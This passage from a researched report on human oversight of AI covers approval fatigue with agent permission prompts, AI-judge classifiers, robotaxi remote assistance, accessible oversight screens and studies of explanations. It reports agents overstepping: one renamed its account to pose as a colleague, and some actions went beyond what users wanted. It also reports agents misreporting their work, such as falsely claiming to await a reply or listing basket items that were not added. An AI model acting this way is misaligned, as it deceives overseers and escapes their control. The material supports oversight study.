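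Even 15 reviewers would be busy 95% of the time, which leaves almost no slack. If one is ill, the other 14 can review 980 cases, leaving 20 for the next day. If 200 cases arrive in an hour, the team can review 150, so 50 have to wait. If each reviewer spends a quarter of the day on breaks and training, the agency needs 20 people instead of 15.

The six minutes are an assumption. A real agency would have to measure how long a competent review takes, including for difficult cases. Using the speed at which staff currently approve cases would be circular, because overworked reviewers are already being less thorough than they should be.

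### Approving an agent's actions

A person who supervises an AI agent may have to answer dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon. An alarm sounds when a measurement passes a limit, but an approval prompt usually appears because the action belongs to a category, such as running a command or changing a file. Most actions in the category are harmless, so the right answer is nearly always "allow". This makes the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe easy to understand.

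Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Like a low override rate, this figure doesn't show how carefully users looked at the prompts, or whether the 7% they refused included the dangerous actions.

Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on automatic approval, a setting that lets an AI agent act without asking. New users used it to approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

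Experienced users may have moved from reviewing each action to supervising the agent as it works and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be better oversight than clicking "allow" every time. The figures can't establish that, because people also interrupt an agent to add information or because it is slow, and those who persist for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Someone who has turned off the prompts also has to notice problems unaided among actions that are mostly fine, and people are bad at keeping up that kind of attention.

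Developers can reduce permission prompts, just as plant engineers reduce alarms. One method is a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites an agent can reach, so that actions within those boundaries need no approval. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The remaining prompts are more likely to matter. The method works only if the boundaries are right, since an agent can still delete important files inside the sandbox.

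Another method is to have a second AI model judge each action and block the risky ones. Anthropic's version, released in March 2026, wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but let through 17% of a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. It spares users many pointless prompts, but some dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them first. Whether that is safer than asking the user depends on how many dangerous actions the user would catch.

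An agent that asks for approval can wait for an answer, whereas an overheating reactor keeps getting hotter while its alarm goes unanswered. A single agent therefore can't cause a flood of prompts. But if someone runs six agents and each stops for approval every three minutes, two prompts arrive per minute, which is twice the rate that *EEMUA 191* classes as very likely unacceptable. Although the agents can wait, the person has a reason to hurry, because each agent's work stops until they answer.

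### When many cars need help at once

Robotaxis drive themselves but can send requests to remote assistants in ambiguous situations. The assistants answer questions and suggest routes, while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo, the largest American operator, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for about 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

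This ratio can work because few cars normally need help at the same moment. Suppose each car needs one minute of help every two hours. An assistant with 43 cars then gets about one request every three minutes and is busy a little over a third of the time. If something makes every car need help once every ten minutes, the assistant gets 43 requests in that time and can answer only ten, which leaves 33 cars waiting, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

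Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a large power cut darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the requests spiked and a backlog built up. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

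The requests surged because they all had the same cause, much as one stopped pump can set off a dozen alarms. Doubling the staff would have helped only a little if demand rose tenfold. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, which resembles suppressing redundant alarms. A company that supervises many copies of one AI system should expect such surges, because the copies are likely to struggle in the same situations. It needs either enough staff for the worst hour or a system that can wait safely for help.

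### Errors that set off no alarm

All these rules depend on engineers knowing what to measure. They can calculate the pressure at which a tank fails and set an alarm below it. An AI system that ranks a good applicant 350th crosses no such limit, because the score is a valid number and the software is working as designed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking for Turner, the agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The software allowed every step, so there was no limit to trigger an alarm.

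Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of them attempts to answer research questions. The mistake that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a piece of software flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

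An AI model annotated the runs, with one copy reading each run, and it marked only 38 of its records as high confidence. In some runs it placed the origin of the failure earlier than human annotators had placed the decisive mistake, though the model and the humans were answering slightly different questions. All the runs had failed, so they can't show how often a warning prevents a failure. The percentages are therefore rough, but they suggest that a person who relies on an agent to report trouble will often not be told.

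Software can recognise some failures. In 26 of 58 runs from one of the systems, a content filter at the company supplying the AI model stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search found these cases, so an alarm could have too. The alarm would have met the standards' test, because the overseer could discard the answer and run the task again.

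A mistaken belief about who has received a message is harder to catch this way. A second AI model could compare the agent's beliefs with the evidence in the record, and Wang and colleagues judge that independent checks like this could have caught most of the failures they studied. But a checker that flags too much adds to the false alarms, and when it misses an error, the overseer gets no warning.

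## Whether the overseer can see, understand and reach the controls

When software flags a doubtful answer, the flag has no effect unless the overseer sees it, understands it and acts on it. The overseer does this through an interface, meaning the screens, sounds and controls that connect them to the system. A bad interface can stop an overseer from intervening even if they have the time, skill and will to do so.

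### One override in six steps

Suppose our recruiter's tool has misread a scanned CV and put a well-qualified applicant in 350th place. The tool recorded that the scan was poor and shows a small grey icon beside the score. But the screen lists 30 applicants at a time in order of score, so the icon is on the twelfth page, and the recruiter has to notice it there before they can correct the error.

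The recruiter then has to open the evidence. If the tool shows only the text it extracted from the CV, and that text is missing two jobs, the evidence will seem to support the low score. The recruiter needs the scanned CV itself, which may be in another system.

After spotting the missing jobs, the recruiter has to find the control that changes the result, perhaps in a menu under a name like "amend disposition". An overseer may also find a control and be unable to work it. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled to override software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. In the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, the crew found the switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand to raise the nose. They couldn't move it, most likely because of the force of the air on the tail at that speed.

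The recruiter also needs permission to change the system's output. Polish clerks could change an unemployed person's profile in the software, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

The software may then require a reason. Finally, the recruiter has to see whether the override worked. A "saved" message may mean only that the database has recorded the change, while the rejection letter is still in the email system's queue. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in the same way.

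A failure at any step prevents the override. If each of the six steps goes right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the recruiter completes only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the overrides that are needed. Making one step perfect raises this to 59%, so improving only the warning icon would probably help only a little. The log may not show which step is weak. If it records only completed overrides, a recruiter who gave up halfway looks the same as one who agreed with the tool.

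### One click to accept, a written reason to reject

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in a case. Its recommendations cover deportation, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the country. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents about the tool that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The documents show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

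The Home Office, quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office, says that staff consider the recommendations and can accept or reject them, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool". Both accounts could be true, because officials may be free to reject a recommendation and still find it quicker to accept, especially when they have a backlog.

Privacy International complained to the regulator in August 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the group argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The documents are good evidence of how the tool works, but its design alone can't show how often officials accept recommendations they should have rejected.

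The imbalance could leave officials with the least time to read the cases that most need careful reading. Suppose an official has to deal with 60 recommendations in a seven-hour day, or one every seven minutes. If explaining a rejection takes five minutes, the official has two minutes left to read the file, unless they take time from another case.

Having to write reasons for an override probably makes officials less willing to override the tool without improving their judgement. That helps only if they have been replacing many correct answers with wrong ones. Written reasons also help the person affected and whoever has to fix the tool. The extra work doesn't stop determined reviewers from overriding, as Allegheny's screeners showed.

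But an agency should choose this threshold after looking at which mistakes its reviewers make. It could ask for a short reason for every acceptance and rejection, or for full reasons in a random sample of both. The shorter period in which officials can change an acceptance seems hard to justify, since an official may learn only afterwards that the recommendation was wrong. The EDPS also warns that even the colours used to display a decision can lead an operator to accept it hastily.

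### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

A better interface can improve overseers' working day without making their oversight effective. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant on the course chatted with 159 students about their weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors read anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on at least five a week, explaining how the assistant should have behaved.

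To judge whether this was good work, the researchers looked at whether it was stimulating and tolerable, and whether it gave the tutors a sense of mastery, enough autonomy and contact with other people. They sat in on 12 weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. They did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

At the first workshop, tutors called the task boring and said they didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. In week 9, the researchers added five features to the screen:

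- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length;
- a button for saving a conversation for later;
- an inbox with comments on the tutor's own feedback;
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors;
- a way to send the student a message.

They also rewrote the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback so far, mainly telling it to keep explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints.

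Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because it let them concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating. One tutor said the sharing page gave them "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But all except one rated the task as offering no more human contact than before, perhaps because sharing conversations had made them notice what was missing. Ratings of how tolerable the work was fell somewhat, though the tutors' other work was probably growing towards the end of the semester.

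Before the sharing page existed, some tutors worked around the old screen by passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels. One later corrected the assistant through messages meant for students. If an organisation leaves a step out of its interface, overseers may improvise one, with less protection for the people whose data they are reading.

The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and they had some reason to. The lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students, so their feedback changed the assistant only once in three months. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing link between what overseers do and how the system behaves.

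It also couldn't establish what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. A screen can show tutors where they disagree, but somebody responsible for the course has to decide what the assistant should do. Otherwise, each tutor has to decide again for every conversation.

The study had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, so it can't separate the effects of the six changes. It is better evidence of what bothers overseers than of how to fix those problems. Tutors who use the popular filter to choose the most interesting conversations could miss a dull mistake that the assistant repeats in hundreds of others.

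### When the overseer has a disability

A company can have a fully accessible application form but a reviewing screen that a blind recruiter can't use. Applicants with disabilities need a form they can complete, a fair assessment, and a decision they can understand and challenge, while reviewers with disabilities need to be able to work through the queue, examine the evidence and use the controls at the pace of the job.

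Sometimes the overseer is also the person at risk. The European Disability Forum's *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2022) gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who can't use its oversight interface.

Control rooms have detailed design guidance, but it was written for selected and trained operators. The international standard *ISO 11064* covers the layout, workstations, displays and controls of control centres. Under it, designers should start from the operators' tasks and involve the operators. Under *NUREG-0700*, the American nuclear regulator's guide to reviewing control-room interfaces, important information should not depend on colour alone. Designers in this field usually size workstations for people ranging from a small woman (5th percentile) to a large man (95th percentile). A wheelchair user's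 reach may fall outside that range.

American reactor operators have to pass a medical examination that covers colour vision and hearing. An employer that gives an oversight task to its existing HR staff doesn't screen them this way and would usually struggle to justify doing so. The display therefore has to suit whoever does the job.

Two standards for ordinary software come closer to this. The *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines* (WCAG), from the organisation that sets web standards, contain testable requirements at three levels, A, AA and AAA, of which laws usually require the first two. The 2021 edition of *EN 301 549*, the European standard for accessible technology, adopts the A and AA requirements of WCAG 2.1. It also covers hardware and other software, and lists the user needs a product should meet. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility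 Act, has a similar list, which includes use without vision, hearing or colour perception, and with limited strength, reach or cognition.

### Colour and sound

About 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have a colour-vision deficiency, most often one that makes reds, greens and oranges hard to tell apart. At these rates, a team of eight male and seven female reviewers has about a 50% chance of including at least one person who is affected. In an ICO case study, a hiring manager sees each candidate rated red, amber or green. If the screen shows only coloured dots, a manager with this deficiency may mistake a red candidate for a green one.

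WCAG forbids using colour as the only visual means of conveying information, and designers can easily comply by adding a word or a shape. In the Turin experiment, priorities shown in red, orange and yellow seemed to help people during an alarm flood. An operator who can't tell red from orange would probably benefit less unless the list also gave the priority in words.

A deaf overseer can't hear a sound-only alarm, and one with partial hearing loss may miss it. Age-related hearing loss usually begins with high frequencies, so an older operator may hear colleagues well but miss a high-pitched tone. *EN 301 549* calls for at least one way of using a product that doesn't require hearing. For an alarm, this could be a message that stays on the screen, a light or a vibrating device. The replacement also has to attract attention, because an operator who is looking elsewhere can miss a message in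 the corner of the screen. A rapidly flashing light attracts attention but can trigger seizures, so WCAG limits flashes to three a second.

### Screen readers, charts and live updates

Many blind people use a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. A screen reader presents one item at a time, whereas a sighted reviewer can glance down a list and spot the odd one out. Charts are especially hard to read this way. Ather Sharif and colleagues found that screen-reader users extracted information from online charts 61% less accurately than other people and took about three times as long.

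WCAG requires a text alternative for charts and other images. A caption such as "scores by applicant group" would tell a blind supervisor almost nothing, and even a good summary contains only what its author thought important. To look for an unexpected pattern, such as low scores for scanned CVs, the supervisor needs the underlying numbers in a table they can sort and search. But an X-ray with a coloured patch over a suspicious area has no text version that would let a blind person check the diagnosis independently.

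Live updates are also difficult to present through a screen reader. WCAG requires designers to mark status messages so that a screen reader can announce them without moving the user away from their work. If the software announces every change, the overseer can't hear the file they are reading, and if it announces none, they may approve a recommendation that has changed since they read it. No screen reader could have kept up with the alarms at Milford Haven. Designers therefore have to decide which updates should interrupt the overseer and which ones the overseer can look up later.

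### Limited movement and limited time

Some people work with a keyboard alone, a switch, voice commands or an eye tracker, and may need several seconds for what others do with one click. WCAG requires everything to work from a keyboard interface, which many of these devices imitate. The newer version 2.2 also requires most buttons to have a minimum size or enough space around them, which helps a reviewer with a tremor when "approve" is next to "reject". Being able to undo a choice helps too. A short period for changing an acceptance, like IPIC's, could be especially hard on someone who often presses the wrong button.

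WCAG also requires that users can turn off or extend most time limits, except for real-time events and limits essential to the activity. The designer of an AI agent has little reason to put a deadline on approvals. But if a plant operator needs ten seconds to reach a control and the process allows five, a longer time limit on the screen won't help. The employer has to move the control, add another way to operate it, automate the first response or share the task between two people.

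Safety features can also make controls less accessible. A stop button that has a cover or requires both hands is less likely to be pressed by accident, but it is harder to use with limited dexterity.

### Language

An overseer may be able to see all the text on a screen but not understand it. WCAG requires a page to identify its language so that screen readers pronounce the text correctly, but only its highest level, AAA, addresses how difficult the text is. A tool could therefore meet the lower levels that laws usually require and still show a message such as "low-confidence inference due to extraction degradation". A recruiter reading in a second language might not realise that this means the software had trouble reading the CV.

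The EDPS recommends simple, clear language but warns against oversimplifying. "Check the original CV: two pages were unreadable" is simpler than a technical error message and gives the recruiter more information. Translating the interface can help, but translating the evidence needs more care, because a reviewer who can't read an applicant's original statement and relies on a software translation may be using one AI system's output to check another.

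### Blind people checking AI

Research on blind people who check AI tools in daily life gives some idea of how blind overseers might manage. Haley MacLeod and colleagues reported in 2017 that blind people trusted automatic descriptions of pictures on social media a great deal. When a description didn't fit the rest of a post, they tended to invent details to reconcile the two. In an experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, wording that emphasised the chance of error made participants more likely to suspect that a description was wrong.

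Rahaf Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in 2024 about how they verify the output of such tools. Participants tried the tools in different ways, compared them with other devices, used touch and other non-visual skills, and sometimes asked a sighted person. Like Allegheny's screeners, they looked for evidence the system hadn't supplied.

Having too many things to check can be a barrier at work. Claudia Flores-Saviaga and colleagues studied ten visually impaired programmers who used AI coding assistants. The assistants helped, but could offer so many suggestions that participants wanted "AI timeouts". Some also found it hard to move between the AI's code and their own.

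None of these studies measured the catch rate of a disabled person assigned to an oversight job, so the claims above about how particular screens would affect reviewers and operators are inferences from general accessibility research and from how the software works. These inferences are strong where a barrier is absolute, as when a blind reviewer's only evidence is an unlabelled chart, but weaker on how much a given improvement would raise someone's catch rate or how much extra time an employer should allow.

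### Does Article 16(l) cover the overseer's screen?

Article 16(l) of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems meet accessibility requirements in accordance with two directives, the European Accessibility Act and a 2016 directive on the websites and apps of public bodies. The Digital Omnibus has postponed this duty along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

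*AI Act Implementation Toolkit* (Noori, 2025), a guide for disability organisations, interprets the article as requiring all high-risk systems to be accessible to everyone. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, interprets it more narrowly, as applying only to systems already covered by EU accessibility law, such as those in self-service terminals, consumer banking and online shops. Mondaq's *The European Accessibility Act* lists computers, smartphones and e-books among the products and services covered, but not recruitment software for employers. If the narrow reading is right, the recruiter's laptop may have to be accessible while the ranking tool on it does not.

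Public agencies could be in a different position because the 2016 directive exempts their internal websites only if they were published before 23 September 2019, and only until the agency substantially revises them. A benefits officer who reviews decisions in a newer browser-based system might therefore be protected on either reading.

The narrow reading relies on the words "in accordance with", which arguably bring in the two directives' limits as well as their requirements. But under this reading, the article would mostly repeat duties that providers already have. The broad reading also fits the Act's stated purpose better. The European Union's *Recital 80 Protection and equality of persons with disabilities* calls for "full and equal access for everyone potentially affected by or using AI technologies". Overseers use the system, so this wording includes them. The European Disability Forum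 pointed out in 2022 that other EU laws already apply the European Accessibility Act's criteria to products outside its scope.

The broad reading therefore seems stronger, though a recital can't create a duty that the article itself doesn't contain. It would cover an oversight screen that the provider supplies as part of the system, but might not cover a dashboard that an employer builds on top, because Article 16 binds providers.

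Employers have a separate duty under the EU's employment equality directive to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. They can give a blind recruiter a screen reader and more time per case, but they usually can't rewrite the vendor's software. Hogan Lovells advises organisations to require accessibility in their contracts and to test against EN 301 549 and WCAG. Before buying a tool, an employer should also ask disabled staff to complete a real override with it, because a tool that passes every item on a checklist can still take a screen-reader user twenty minutes per case.

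## When explanations help a reviewer to intervene

A reviewer who can open the file and work the controls still has to judge whether the system's output is wrong. Designers often try to help by adding an explanation, meaning information about how the system reached an output or how far to rely on it. Explanations have often made people more likely to accept an output without making them better at spotting a wrong one, but they can help when they let a reviewer check quickly for a mistake.

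### Six ways to explain one refused loan

In the earlier example, a bank's scoring tool recommends refusing a nurse a loan because it counted the three weeks between two contracts as unemployment. The loan officer might see any of these explanations.

| Kind | What it provides | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | How much each fact raised or lowered the score | Recent unemployment −23, time in current job −11, income +9 |
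| Examples | Past cases that resemble this one | Three earlier applicants with similar files, two of whom defaulted |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have led to a different result | With no unemployment in the past year, the tool would recommend approval |
| Confidence score | An estimate of how likely the output is to be right | Refuse, 71% confident |
| Written reason | An account in ordinary language | The applicant's income is unstable because she was recently unemployed |
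| Record of steps | What an AI agent did, in order | Opened payslips; found none for 3 to 24 March; recorded unemployment; recommended refusal |

The feature weights, counterfactual, written reason and record of steps all mention unemployment, so an officer who doubts that the nurse was unemployed knows what to check. Only the record shows that the idea came from a gap between payslips. None of the four shows that she was changing jobs, which the officer can learn only from her contracts or by asking her.

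Explanations can also be inaccurate. A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 71% of the recommendations marked "71%" are right. A language model's written reason may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a sensible reason is weak evidence for the answer.

### Understanding a tool and catching its mistakes

An officer can understand how the tool reached a score, and trust the tool, without being able to tell that the score is wrong. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output from its inputs, and to say what the output would be after a small change to the inputs. Participants became less accurate as the calculation grew longer. An officer who could do both tasks with the bank's tool could say exactly how many points the nurse lost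 for unemployment, but wouldn't know from this that she had only been between contracts.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured understanding, reliance and error detection separately. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with help from a statistical model. In the first experiment, some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but both versions almost always made the same predictions, so the conditions differed mainly in presentation.

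People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-fact model without weights, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it far too highly. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

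The result held when the researchers scaled prices down to typical American levels. They suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at. In a later experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out an apartment's unusual layout, which the weights had not done. Among them, the difference between people with and without weights almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public and the apartment was invented, so estate agents might have done better.

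Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. These experiments suggest that people can interpret an output correctly and still accept a serious mistake in it.

An improvement in average accuracy can hide the same problem. Suppose the bank's tool makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong. Without explanations, officers catch 50 of the wrong ones and override 72 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 122 mistakes. Explanations make the officers more willing to agree, so they catch only 35 of the wrong ones and override 27 of the right ones. The total number of mistakes falls to 92, but the officers miss 15 more of the tool's mistakes. Their d′, which measures how well they tell wrong recommendations from right ones, rises only from about 1.4 to 1.5, so almost all of the change is in their willingness to override.

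The bank could truthfully report that explanations had improved its decisions, even though an applicant like the nurse would be less likely to get help from the officer. The same effect might be why Vaccaro and colleagues, in their second analysis, found larger gains over people working alone when explanations were given.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

People don't check everything they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking, perhaps without noticing, against what they stand to gain from it. In a simple version of this argument, a reviewer checks an output when

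c < p × d × L.

Here c is the time or effort a check takes, p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, and L is the harm an uncaught mistake would do to the reviewer. Suppose the officer thinks 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check would reveal 80% of the mistakes, and each uncaught mistake causes the officer an hour of trouble. Checking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so a 30-second check is worth the officer's while but a six-minute check isn't.

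An explanation can therefore help by making a check quicker or more likely to work, but it can also do harm by making the output more convincing. If a well-written reason persuades the officer that only 1% of such recommendations are wrong, the average saving falls to 29 seconds, and even the 30-second check takes longer than it saves. L is the officer's loss, not the nurse's, so an officer who loses nothing by refusing a good applicant has little reason to check, however clear the explanation.

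Suppose the tool also lowers the nurse's score because it has misread her agency contract as ending next month. If it highlights the clause it relied on, the officer can see in ten seconds that the contract renews automatically. If it shows only "contract type: −12", the officer has no text to check and would need figures on how often agency workers repay their loans to judge whether 12 points is too many.

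Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the true exit of a maze among four possible ones. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much easier than solving a large maze.

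In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer. Explanations that were easier to check led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. A highlighted route was easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

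The researchers had expected the route to help in the medium-sized mazes too. They predicted that people would check more when checking was easier, but not how much easier it would have to be. Checking was also unusually rewarding in the mazes, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The nurse has no such flaw to find, because "recent unemployment" looks the same whether it is true or false.

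### Earlier experiments with confidence scores and reasons

Several well-known experiments were done before language models could write fluent reasons for almost anything. They are now partly out of date, but they established the results that later studies had to explain.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that researchers had credited explanations with improving people's accuracy in studies where the AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one of these studies, people detected fake reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

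One study used tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Its 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw highlighted phrases in the review, or a short written argument for an exam answer. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the answer and the confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the AI's answer 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

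Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate on the beer reviews and exam questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped somewhat even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves. The researchers also showed people the case against the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

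The argument about effort fits these results. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlights could save them very little time. The experiment is weaker evidence about confidence scores, because everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its score. The researchers had also recalibrated the scores for the reviews, since the model's own scores were poor estimates of its accuracy. A bank that displayed uncorrected scores might mislead its officers.

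Clinicians did not use explanations much better. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. A simulated AI recommended a drug, and one recommendation in three was wrong. Specialists had rated each drug for each patient, from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them, although always following the AI would have scored 0.667.

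When the AI's recommendation was wrong and had no explanation, the clinicians' average score was 0.298. It was 0.262 when they also saw four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI, and 0.327 when they saw relevant prescribing rules. Only the 0.262 was significantly lower than the score without recommendations, and the researchers found no significant differences between the kinds of explanation. This is good evidence that the explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but weak evidence that they made its effect worse. Clinicians who said they knew machine learning well tended to be more confident in their choices and less accurate.

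In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported a similar experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians, who judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when coloured patches showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. A model deliberately biased towards, for example, diagnosing pneumonia in older patients lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the patches and by 9.1 with them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the patches did little to reveal the bias.

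### Doctors and a language model's reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step, which gives a doctor more to check than a coloured patch does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the study appeared. The output took one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

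Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those who worked without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's mistakes, but some of the radiologists' gain may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, if only the first item counts. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference, though they point out that this also removes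 the cases where the model's help mattered most. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

The results for wrong diagnoses are more relevant to oversight. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% if they saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning may have made good advice more useful, but it doesn't seem to have helped radiologists catch more errors.

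Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed the first one 80% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. But the model's mistakes differed between formats, so those on the list may have been harder to spot.

### Following an agent through a browser

An agent's record of its steps can be so long that people stop reading it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records what it does in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

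In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. In another task, the agent was ordering food, and its record listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the record, but the basket contained only two items.

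The second study tested three ways of summarising the record. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked the agent's claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

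Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one step, for example by visiting the right website but reading the price for the wrong day. A summary of the plan doesn't show that kind of mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It marked whether the agent had met each requirement and linked each one to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

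| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, and that the whole gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers with the new display than with the ordinary record. Participants recognised errors faster with the new display, but they also felt more confident when they missed one. With 12 participants, both differences are uncertain.

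The marks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. The display also couldn't show whether the agent had missed a better source, which several participants wanted to know.

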